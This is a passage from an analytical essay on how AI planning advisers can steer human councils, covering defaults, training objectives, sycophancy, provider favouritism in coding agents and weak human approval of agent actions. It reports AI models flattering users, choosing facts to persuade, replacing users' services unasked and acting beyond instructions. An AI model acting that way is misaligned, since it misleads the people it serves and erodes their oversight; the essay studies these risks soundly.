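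The chatbot also held a short conversation before each decision. In the easy version, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. In the hard version, it described several artists in terms of one another ("twice as many shows" as the first, half the pay) and told the person to remember one of them. People found the hard version more demanding, and it strengthened some of the effects. A council may therefore rely more on its planner's recommendation after two hours of detailed questions than it would when fresh.

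Conversation also lets a planner tailor its descriptions to each person. A printed menu gives everyone the same description, and a journalist can read it later. A planner that talks to each councillor separately could tell Ines that the express bus is the cleanest affordable plan, Jonas that it is the easiest to cancel, and Marta that it leaves the road budget alone. All three statements could be true, but each councillor would hear only one. To choose what to tell each councillor, the planner would have to predict what will persuade them. Pilli and Nallur tested whether language models could predict individual choices from demographic details and the earlier chat. The results were mixed, but including the chat made the predictions significantly more accurate for several of the problems.

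Unlike a leaflet, a planner can answer follow-up questions, which gives it a second chance to steer the choice. If Ines objects that the express bus serves too few people without cars, the planner can immediately say that the route could be extended later. That may be exactly what she needs to know. The planner may also have chosen it from several true answers because it ends the objection. A planner might prefer the answer that wins approval because of what its developers optimised it for.

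But the person can ask questions too. Ines could ask what the orbital buses would do for the same money, or for the best argument against the recommendation. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that dialogue may make an attempt to persuade more obvious, which could lead people to resist it. Pilli and Nallur describe work by Yamamoto in which a chatbot led people to ask more questions and reflect for longer by ending its replies suggestively. Neither of the two larger experiments let an assistant argue for its recommendation over several turns, so they can't show whether these benefits outweigh the planner's advantages.

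### Unavoidable defaults and strong preferences

The plans have to appear in some order, and something has to happen if the council does nothing, but some presentations follow people's own choices more closely than others. In the organ-donation experiment, 79 per cent of people agreed to donate when they had to decide without a default. The opt-out default, at 82 per cent, came much closer to that figure than the opt-in default did. The council can make a similar check by taking a provisional vote before anyone sees the planner's recommendation. It can also give each councillor the plans in a different order. But people who are asked to choose don't always decide. When Virginia required people to state whether they would donate, about 24 per cent of the first million said they were undecided.

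Telling the council that the planner has marked a favourite may not help much. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether anyone tells them about the nudge.

That finding and the pension research both support another reply, that people with strong preferences will resist. Choi and colleagues report that when employers set contributions to rise automatically, only 40 per cent of the employees concerned let the first increase go ahead. In the earlier example, the councillor who valued the buses' advantage at 20 chose them whatever the default was. A planner is unlikely to persuade a council to accept a motorway it has opposed for years by listing it first.

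A good planner tends to produce close choices. It discards plans that are worse on every count, and if it shortlists the plans that suit the council best, those plans will be close in overall value. Halimeh and colleagues' participants faced such a choice, among four items that all matched their stated wishes. If a councillor really values two plans equally, steering her toward one does her no harm by her own standards, although it may matter a great deal to residents. But she may seem indifferent only because she has not yet worked out how much she values access. In that case, steering her through presentation settles a question about ends that she would have wanted to settle herself.

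Influence over close choices also adds up. If a thousand councils used the same planner and its wording swayed them as much as the coffee and hotel customers were swayed, about 180 would adopt a different plan. Each council might well be satisfied with its choice and could truthfully say it had been free to choose otherwise.

### When the chooser is an AI agent

A busy council might ask an AI agent to pick the plan as well. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested how seven language models respond to defaults. In one game, each model acted as one of four players and decided how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a shared pool. The researchers filled in a number in advance and measured how much this increased the model's likelihood of choosing it.

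On average, the models' choices in that game shifted toward whatever number was pre-filled, even 26, which made sense neither for a selfish player nor for the group. Models followed the default less when the prompt invited them to pick whatever number they preferred, and the same model could follow it strongly under one phrasing and hardly at all under another. The models could answer only with a number, and the GPT models ran with their reasoning turned off, so an agent with time to deliberate might behave differently. But Montero-Porras and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cherep and colleagues in which AI agents responded to nudges much more strongly than people do.

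Handing the choice to an agent may therefore increase the influence of whoever writes the list of plans. But an agent is easier to test than a councillor, because the council can show it the same four plans in a hundred different combinations of order and wording, clearing its memory each time, and count how often its pick changes.

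## What the adviser is optimised for

A planner may be able to steer a council through wording or defaults. Whether it does so depends largely on its objective, the quantity that its training or search increases. Drexler argues in section 25 of his 2019 report that the right objective removes the pressure to manipulate. He is writing about "oracles", Nick Bostrom's term for AI systems that answer questions instead of acting. An oracle still affects the world through the people who follow its advice, so confining a system to advice doesn't make it safe.

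### Results, and results given acceptance

Suppose a planner proposes a plan p and describes it in words m. Let q(p, m) be the probability that the council accepts, V(p) the value of the result if it does, and V₀ the value of the status quo. A developer could score the advice by the result it is likely to bring about:

*Results objective:* q(p, m) × V(p) + (1 − q(p, m)) × V₀

Or the developer could score it by the result on the assumption that the council accepts:

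*Conditional objective:* V(p)

The wording m affects the score only under the results objective. Suppose the status quo is worth 0, a tram is worth 10, and an honest description gives the tram a 0.3 chance of acceptance. Under the results objective, the advice scores 3. If the planner overstates the passenger numbers and the chance rises to 0.9, the score rises to 9. Under the conditional objective, the advice scores 10 either way.

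Drexler expects an adviser optimised for results to distort at least its estimates of costs, benefits and risks. He argues that under the conditional objective, only the system's competence limits the quality of those estimates. He does not claim that the argument is new, and it is mathematically sound.

But the conditional objective neither rewards nor penalises overstatement. If another part of the training slightly rewards rosy descriptions, V(p) does nothing to offset that. Developers would have to reward accuracy separately, for instance by comparing the planner's passenger forecasts with later counts. The conditional objective also leaves out whether anyone would accept the plan. It ranks the tram above a plan worth 9 that the council would probably adopt, although a menu eases this problem because the planner can offer both.

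### Whose values score the plan

The formula does not specify where V comes from. If V measures minutes saved, a planner can follow the conditional objective perfectly and describe its plan with complete honesty, yet propose a ring road to a council that cares about access.

The change of objective may help little, as Romer and Rosenthal's budget model shows. If the chooser's ideal budget is 50, the proposer's is 90 and the status quo is 20, a proposer that cares about results offers 80. A proposer with the conditional objective offers 90, the chooser refuses, and the budget stays at 20. If the status quo is 0, both proposers offer 90 and the chooser accepts. The conditional objective stops the proposer from tailoring its offer to the most the chooser will accept, but only a different V would bring the offer nearer to 50.

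Drexler's Pareto menus do not require a single V. But Drexler notes that the conditional objective does not protect against options that meet a goal as worded in a way nobody wanted. A plan could cut the average commute by closing the bus routes with the longest journeys, so that those passengers stop commuting. Avoiding such a plan depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed.

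### Learning from those who accepted

Drexler's argument requires that the value of an outcome, given an action, not depend on how likely the action is. This holds when the planner can estimate what would happen if any particular council adopted the plan. But a planner trained on past records has data only on what happened where councils adopted it, and those councils may be unusual.

Suppose a tram is worth 16 in each of 50 dense cities and 4 in each of 50 spread-out ones, so the average across all 100 is 10. If 40 of the dense cities and 10 of the spread-out ones build trams, the average among the adopters is 13.6. A planner that learned from the adopters would overestimate the average value of a tram by more than a third.

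The planner's wording can now affect the average again. If it describes trams in a way that discourages the 10 spread-out cities from adopting them, the average among adopters rises to 16, even though each of those cities loses a benefit of 4. Training on this average would reward the planner for talking some councils out of a plan that would have helped them.

Developers can correct for differences they have recorded, such as density. They can also score plans in simulation, whether or not anyone adopts them, as Drexler's design service does. The result depends on how well the simulator represents the cities that rejected the plans, and there is the least evidence about those cities.

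### When approval is the target

A transport plan takes ten years to show its value, which is too slow for training, so developers often use human judgement instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If people judge plans by reading them, this process comes close to optimising q(p, m) itself.

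| Proposal | Value if adopted | Chance of acceptance | Results objective | Conditional objective | Approval alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram, described honestly | 10 | 0.30 | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Tram, overstated | 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Free parking | 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.95 |

In these invented figures, the results objective favours the overstated tram, which is at least a good plan, while approval alone favours free parking. Approval alone is worse in that respect than the objective Drexler warned against, because it gives no weight to what happens after the vote. Careful raters who check the claims would narrow the gap, since the overstated tram would then lose approval.

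In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Researchers call the tendency to affirm what a user believes or wants to hear *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update and began withdrawing it within days. The user test measured approval, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval.

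Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training increases agreement with a user's false belief. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a model agrees with a false claim half the time before training, and the multiplier is twice as large for agreement as for correction, agreement rises to two-thirds. Doubling β squares the ratio to four, and agreement rises to 80 per cent. If the reward favours correction by the same margin, agreement falls to one-third, or to 20 per cent with β doubled.

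The researchers tested this with many questions that each included a user's mistake. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Sampling more answers and keeping the one with the highest reward increased sycophancy on those questions, and reduced it on the questions where corrections scored higher on average.

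### How much of the sycophancy comes from approval

Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large models already agreed with users' opinions before any training on feedback, and that such training neither increased the tendency nor removed it. Human preferences, the usual explanation for sycophancy, may therefore not fully account for it, although *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic answers.

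*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the earlier finding. It reports three tests of sycophancy on three model families whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Training on preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the tendency was present by the end of the previous stage, in which models learn to imitate example answers. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and developers of commercial assistants may train harder for approval. The result also fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues better than it first appears to, because increases on some questions and decreases on others could leave the average almost unchanged.

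*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. The first is deferring to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every model tested did this even when it had only been trained to predict text. The second is dropping an answer when the user objects. At that same stage, models mostly stood by their answers if the user objected without giving a reason, but every model with later training gave way more often. A councillor who asks an AI planner "Are you sure?" may therefore get a new recommendation without supplying a new fact. The later training includes imitation as well as feedback, however, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of approval.

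Preference data favour agreement with the user less consistently than people usually assume. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three large datasets by how far they endorsed what the user had said. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. On mistaken moral claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. The effect of training on approval thus depends heavily on whose approval developers collect and how they ask for it.

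Developers can also make a model more agreeable without collecting any votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. A planner that keeps notes on each councillor would be in a similar position. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training a model to sound caring raised its rate of wrong answers by about 8 points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the user stated a belief.

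Approval also seems a poor guide to whether advice served a person's ends if it is given before the consequences arrive. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example because the user handed a moral judgement to the system. Severe cases were rare, with even the most common type occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate sample of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed signs, often including regret, that the user had already acted against their own values. They stayed above average when the user had apparently adopted a false belief, perhaps because the user hadn't noticed. These data include only people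 who chose to rate, and don't show how they would have rated a different answer.

A sycophantic planner responds to what the council says but neglects what the council is trying to achieve. If the mayor mentions liking trams, the planner rates the tram more highly, even if the mayor most wants access to hospitals. Most of this research measures agreement with views people already hold, so it is weaker evidence that approval training teaches systems to talk people into plans they would otherwise reject, although either behaviour would raise the approval score.

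### Competition for users

Drexler concedes that competition can lead developers to optimise for acceptance again, even if they know how to avoid it. If their success depends on demand for their systems' output, he writes, "Advice that maximizes appeal will often be harmful". He compares such advice to news that attracts attention by being false, a problem familiar from engagement-driven feeds.

Planners could become more persuasive even if no developer trains them to be. If ten companies all use the conditional objective, their planners will still differ in how persuasively they write, because the objective doesn't depend on wording. If cities then renew contracts with the companies whose plans they adopted, the more persuasive planners will spread, and the market will optimise for acceptance even though no single planner does.

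Cities could weaken this pressure by tying renewal to measured results, but contracts usually come up for renewal long before it is clear whether a tram has succeeded. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the training reward a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, just large enough that training no longer increases such agreement. This requires a reliable way to detect that agreement and a developer willing to give up some of its users' approval.

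### Persuading a council that knows what is happening

A result in economics implies that even an alert council can't always protect itself by discounting what a persuasive planner tells it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must report its outcome honestly. The judge updates her beliefs correctly and knows exactly what the prosecutor wants.

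The same numbers apply to transport plans. Suppose 30 of every 100 plans are good, and the council approves any plan that is at least as likely to be good as bad. With no further information the council rejects every plan, and with a perfect test it approves 30. But the planner designs a test that all 30 good plans pass, along with 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half of the 60 plans that pass are good, so the council approves all 60. Approving each plan that passes is reasonable even though the council knows how the test works.

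The council gains nothing from this test. It decides correctly on 70 plans, approving the 30 good ones and rejecting 40 of the bad ones, but it would also have been right about 70 if it had rejected everything without a test. As in the budget model, the proposer has left the chooser just willing to approve.

A planner might do this by choosing which forecasts to run. A rush-hour simulation could pass every good plan along with many that fail residents who work at night, and every published number would still be accurate. A planner trained on approval would gain from choosing such a test, while one with the conditional objective would not.

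Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the planner can't hide or distort a result once it has one. Without that rule, the planner could look at the true facts and then choose which to report, which is closer to what a chatbot does. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this with an ideally rational user over 100 rounds of conversation. In each round, the user voiced an opinion, and the chatbot sometimes replied with whichever true fact best supported it. Users who knew the chatbot might do this were much less likely to become almost certain of something false. But when the chatbot chose its facts to please at least a fifth of the time, even these informed users were more likely to become almost certain of something false than users of an impartial chatbot. Informed users were misled more often by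 selected truths than by invented facts, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

A stricter standard of proof would help the council. If it approved only plans with at least a 75 per cent chance of being good, the planner's best test could let through only 10 bad plans with the 30 good ones, and the council would judge 90 of the 100 plans correctly. But the standard would be hard to keep to when a plan had a 60 per cent chance of being good, because approving that plan is better than rejecting it. The council could instead choose the test itself, or have a rival planner choose it, but whoever chooses it must know which forecasts would expose a bad plan.

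## Decisions hidden in the details of a plan

Suppose the council avoids all the problems described so far. It knows that it wants access for residents without cars, asks specifically for an orbital bus network, and gets an honest plan for one. The plan is 600 pages long, but councillors read only the ten-page summary, which covers the routes, the cost and the opening date. The rest of the plan specifies where each stop goes, how long a traffic light stays green for a bus, whether one ticket covers a change of bus, and when the last bus leaves the hospital. The council approves the whole plan in one vote.

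### Why a request leaves so much open

The council could settle more questions in its brief, but to answer them all it would have to do the planning it wanted to hand over. Many questions also come up only once the work has started. For example, the council might not think about the stop outside the school until a planner finds that the pavement there is too narrow for a shelter.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) recall in *Utility Engineering* that early writers on AI safety stressed that human values are vast and often unspoken. A classic example is an AI that is told to make dinner, finds nothing in the fridge and cooks the family cat. Language models have since learned a lot of common sense from human writing, so they can fill many gaps in their instructions well. Common sense helps less where sensible people disagree, for instance about whether a spare strip of road should become a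 bus lane or parking.

### How small leanings add up

The brief might leave 400 details open, each with two reasonable answers, one slightly better for drivers and one slightly better for bus passengers. A planner that favoured neither group would settle about 200 of them in the drivers' favour, usually between 180 and 220. A planner that picks the drivers' answer 60 per cent of the time would settle about 240 that way. If each of the 40 extra decisions leaves a different 100 residents without a reasonable journey, 4,000 people lose out, nearly a tenth of the 45,000 the network was meant to help.

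A consistent leaning adds up across the details of a plan, while chance differences partly cancel out. If each of n details favours one side with probability 1/2 + d, the expected excess over an even split is n × d, while the typical chance variation is √n / 2. The ratio of the two is 2d√n, which for a 60 per cent leaning is 0.4 with four details and 4 with 400. The same slight leaning therefore matters more in a longer plan, though it is also easier to detect by counting all the details. Leanings can still offset each other if they point in different directions, as when a planner favours drivers on road space and passengers on fares.

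### Provider choices in computer code

Most of the measurements come from software, where a short request produces a long program and a script can identify many of the choices in it. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, gave 17,014 coding prompts to seven language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts covered 30 kinds of task, such as speech recognition and payment processing, and at least five services from different providers could do each one. The researchers identified the provider in about 591,000 valid answers.

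Zhang and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how concentrated models' choices of provider were when prompts asked for new code without naming a provider. The index is 0 when a model uses every provider equally and approaches 1 when it uses only one of many. The median was 0.80, which is what a model would score if it used one of ten providers for 90 per cent of its code and split the rest equally among the other nine. Speech recognition was the most concentrated, with an average of 0.91, and more than 78 per cent of that code used Google's services. The prompts had asked for open-source services, yet Zhang and colleagues describe Google Speech Recognition as proprietary and paid.

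The remaining prompts contained code that already used a service, with instructions to debug it, translate it into Java or change it in some other way. In 2 per cent of about 571,000 answers, the model replaced the user's service with another provider's without being asked. The study began after a researcher asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a program built on Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool, and the model rewrote the program to use Google's paid service.

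The models' choices don't simply follow market share. Microsoft's Azure had 23 per cent of the cloud market but appeared in only 2 per cent of the models' cloud-hosting code. This may still benefit users if the models are choosing the tools they handle best. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, found that the quality of AI-written code can differ by up to 84 per cent between libraries that do similar jobs.

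*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models linked to a cloud provider with three that had no such link. If Google's models choose Google more often than the unlinked models do on the same task, Google's general popularity can't explain the difference. When writing single pieces of code, six of the ten linked models chose their own provider clearly more often than the unlinked models did. The largest excess was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it rose to 39.2 points when that model worked as an agent to build a ten-file project. All seven linked models tested as agents favoured their own provider, even when the prompt listed the alternatives.

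Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google accounted for about 90 per cent of the provider choices in four later files that did unrelated jobs. This may partly reflect Gemini's general preference for Google. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is a better test, because it started with Alibaba in only 4.5 per cent of runs. In those runs, the later files used Alibaba 78 per cent of the time. Catal and colleagues say their results are not evidence of intent.

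### What coding agents pick when nobody specifies

For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent 2,430 everyday, open-ended prompts, such as "i need a database, what should i use", to Anthropic's coding agent, using three Claude models and four starter projects. No prompt named a tool. GitHub Actions took 94 per cent of the picks for automated testing and release, Stripe 91 per cent for payments, and shadcn/ui 90 per cent for interface components. In 12 of the 20 categories, the agent often wrote its own code instead of using an existing tool. It asked a clarifying question and named no clear choice in only 136 responses.

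Both researchers work at Amplifying, a company that helps makers of developer tools measure and improve how coding agents choose and use their products. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that these choices matter, though it also published the raw responses. Claude extracted the picks from its own answers, with about 85 per cent accuracy in a sample of 50. This error matters little for a 94 per cent share but could change the ranking in close categories.

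According to Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, custom code made up 21.4 per cent of the newer Fable 5's picks, compared with 11 per cent of the oldest model's. In one case the agent wrote its own login system, explaining that the service it would otherwise have used needed an account that only the user could create. The agent based its choice on what it could do unaided and never asked the user, who might happily have spent five minutes opening an account. It did disclose this, and it left the code easy to replace. About a third of the custom solutions came with the name of a product that could replace them later.

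Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave the same prompts and projects to Claude Code and to OpenAI's agent, Codex. Because only the agent changed, this is close to a direct measurement of how much the choices depend on which agent proposes them. Their most common choice was the same in seven of 12 categories, and in six of those it was custom code. The table shows some of the tools on which they could be compared.

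| Tool | Purpose | Codex | Claude Code | Acquired by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statsig | Turning features on for some users | 27% | 0% | OpenAI |
| Bun | Running JavaScript | 13% | 63% | Anthropic |
| Twilio | Text messages and notifications | 25% | 59% | Neither |
| Vercel Cron | Scheduled tasks | 20% | 23% | Neither |

Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28 per cent of its answers on the subject but never put it first. Two agents can evidently differ a lot for reasons unrelated to ownership, since the gap for Twilio is even larger and neither company had bought Twilio. Although the Statsig pattern looks like favouritism, Ong warns that the gaps do not show a motive. Training data and the amount of available documentation could also produce them, and the user ends up with the same tool whatever the cause.

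### When a leaning amounts to a goal

The cause does matter for predicting what the system will do next. A planner with a leaning tends to settle open details in one direction, while a planner with a goal picks whatever brings about some outcome and changes its methods when circumstances change. For example, two planners might both specify wide traffic lanes, one because it leans toward them and the other because its goal is faster driving. If new evidence showed that wide lanes slow cars down, the first would keep specifying them and the second would switch to narrow ones.

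To tell these apart, it helps to check whether the leaning is stable across settings, whether it tracks an outcome, and whether it persists when instructions go against it. Claude Code's most common choice stayed the same across about three-quarters of rewordings, but it changed with the project. The agent always recommended Vercel for hosting the two JavaScript websites and usually recommended Railway for the Python one. This pattern could be habit or good advice.

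There is little sign that the coding models choose providers to bring about a particular outcome. If their choices were aimed at increasing certain providers' sales, they should favour the same providers when writing new code and when replacing a user's service. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two patterns, although Google was the most common replacement, at 15 per cent.

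They also tested instructions, on a smaller set of prompts that included many known to trigger replacements. Without instructions, the models replaced the user's service in about 30 per cent of answers. Telling them to use that particular service cut the figure to about 10 per cent. Asking for a fair and objective answer raised it to about 44 per cent, perhaps because the models took this as an invitation to reconsider the user's choice. Overall, the replacements look more like the result of habits than of goals. Those that persisted when the models were told to use the service might be resistance, but carelessness seems more likely, since the models often rewrite whole programs to fix one bug.

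### Whether models have coherent preferences

A model could still have goals that coding tests don't reveal. Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models have value systems of their own. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they preferred, over many pairs. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and some random variation σ(x), and the probability of preferring x to y is

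P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the gap in value into a probability between 0 and 1. This single ranking predicted the choices better in larger models. Circular preferences, like the council majority's over the tram, the buses and the road, made up less than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States.

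*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the idea that a model has a single ranking. If a model has one ranking plus random variation, and prefers A to B 70 per cent of the time and B to C 80 per cent of the time, it must prefer A to C at least 80 per cent of the time. Every model tested broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. This is compatible with the low rate of circular preferences, because a model that prefers A to C only 60 per cent of the time breaks the rule without creating a circle.

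How a question is asked can also change a model's answer considerably. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), some of the 30 models changed their preference for long-term options by more than 20 percentage points when the scenario changed, while others barely changed. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that turn a person's description of what they want into numbers. In its examples of flights, apartments and hotels, no single set of money values fitted a model's answers to different types of question. A planner that converts the council's brief into weights for speed and access may therefore get different weights depending on how its software prompts the model.

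Even a coherent ranking of outcomes may not affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that a single ranking predicted new choices by seven models with 94 per cent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to do well, judges preferred the resulting text 77 per cent of the time.

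So the models did not work harder for what they said they preferred. But a planner could put the same effort into every page and still settle the open details according to its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman describe work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Choosing between two acceptable bus stops seems more like giving advice than making an effort. The evidence that these models' preferences can affect their advice is somewhat better than the evidence that they have a single stable goal, which is weak.

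### What random checks can find

The council can't read 600 pages, but its staff can check a random sample of the details. If 5 per cent of the details lean the wrong way, a sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a sample of 45 has a 90 per cent chance. These chances hardly depend on the plan's length. The sample has to be random because the planner may have put its least controversial decisions in the summary.

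The calculation assumes that the staff will recognise a bad detail. They probably will if a bus stop faces a wall, but probably not if the last bus leaves the hospital at 22:15 instead of 22:45, because either time is reasonable. If they recognise only one in ten of the leaning details, the chance that 20 checks find anything falls to about 0.10. In *The Invisible Hand*, people judged answers in which a model had replaced the user's service, and 87 per cent of their votes were that the answer was acceptable.

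Each of the 400 details in the earlier example had two reasonable answers, so no single choice was wrong, and the leaning appeared only in the total. In a sample of 20, a planner with a 60 per cent leaning would favour drivers about 12 times and a neutral planner about 10 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. The staff would have to classify about 200 details to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the leaning at the usual statistical standard. They would also need to know what a neutral planner would have done, and an even split may not be the right baseline for every city. Catal and colleagues used unlinked models for comparison for this reason.

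A general rule in the brief would make checking easier. The council could write, "Where two options cost about the same, choose the one that is better for people without cars." The rule would settle hundreds of details that the council will never read. Staff could also check any detail against it and find choices that look reasonable but break the rule. A small random sample would then be useful again, provided that staff also check the planner's claims about which options cost about the same.

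## When approval becomes a rubber stamp

A clear brief and random checks help only if the council is willing to reject plans it dislikes. It has the legal right to turn down any plan, but if it knows far less about transport than the planner does, it may have no good reason to reject one plan and approve another.

### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Executives, for example, often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects, although they could refuse. In this theory, real authority depends on who is informed.

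The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects. Some projects would be so bad that neither would pick one blindly, so no project goes ahead if neither learns what each would bring. If the principal learns this, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent learns it, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing.

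Suppose a council is informed about 10 per cent of its decisions and its planner, independently, about 90 per cent. Out of 100 decisions, the council gets its own favourite in 10. The planner gets its favourite in 81, because it is informed and the council isn't (0.9 × 0.9). In the remaining 9, neither is informed and nothing happens. The minutes would still record all 91 plans as freely approved by the council.

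How much the council loses by this depends on how closely the planner's aims match its own. Suppose the council's favourite plan is worth 100 to it. If the planner's favourite is worth 90 to the council on average, the council can expect about 83 per decision. If it is worth only 20, the council can expect about 26. The planner decides 81 per cent of cases either way, so closer aims reduce the council's loss but don't give it more real authority.

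A council also has less reason to check plans when the planner's aims match its own. With these figures, each percentage point added to the council's chance of being informed is worth 0.19 when the aims match well and 0.82 when they match badly. A sensible council that trusts its planner will therefore study the plans less. If a software update later changes the planner's lean, the council may not notice because it has stopped checking.

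Approving plans without studying them can be a reasonable policy, as long as the plans the planner favours are usually better than the status quo. Even an uninformed principal keeps some power if she can verify evidence that the agent shows her. Aghion and Tirole note that she can withhold approval until the agent proves that the project isn't harmful. A council could likewise refuse any plan that comes without passenger data its staff can check.

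In the model, the principal also rubber-stamps more when overloaded or when the decision is urgent. This has a benefit for a company, because a busy boss overrules subordinates less often, and subordinates put more effort into finding projects when they don't expect to be overruled. An AI planner probably works just as hard when it expects a refusal, so the council would benefit little from being overloaded. A planner that produces proposals in seconds can also overload a council easily.

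### Approvals in Claude Code

Until August 2026, the coding agent Claude Code asked for permission by default before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put approvals at 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

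Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that anyone was careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, though the command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

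Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and developers might check more carefully when their own files are at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17 to 5 per cent is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster all along. Still, even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would miss more than half.

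The comparison with the automated reviewer is less certain. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the reviewer missed 17 per cent, and Anthropic advised against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes work. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but notes that the reviewer still missed 11 per cent of the planted commands (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). He would also like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that it has stopped attacks that hide instructions in what the agent reads.

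The 39 per cent figure is more relevant to a council, because approving a plan is closer to what a council does. But the only refusal offered there is "No, keep planning", which, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, keeps the agent in planning mode while the user tells it what to change. Many of the rejections may therefore be requests for edits. If a user sends a plan back twice and then approves it, two of the three responses count as rejections, even if the user liked the basic approach from the start. Sending a plan back with comments is still a real use of authority, arguably more so than a flat refusal, but the figure doesn't measure how much the comments changed.

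### Why people approve what they would not want

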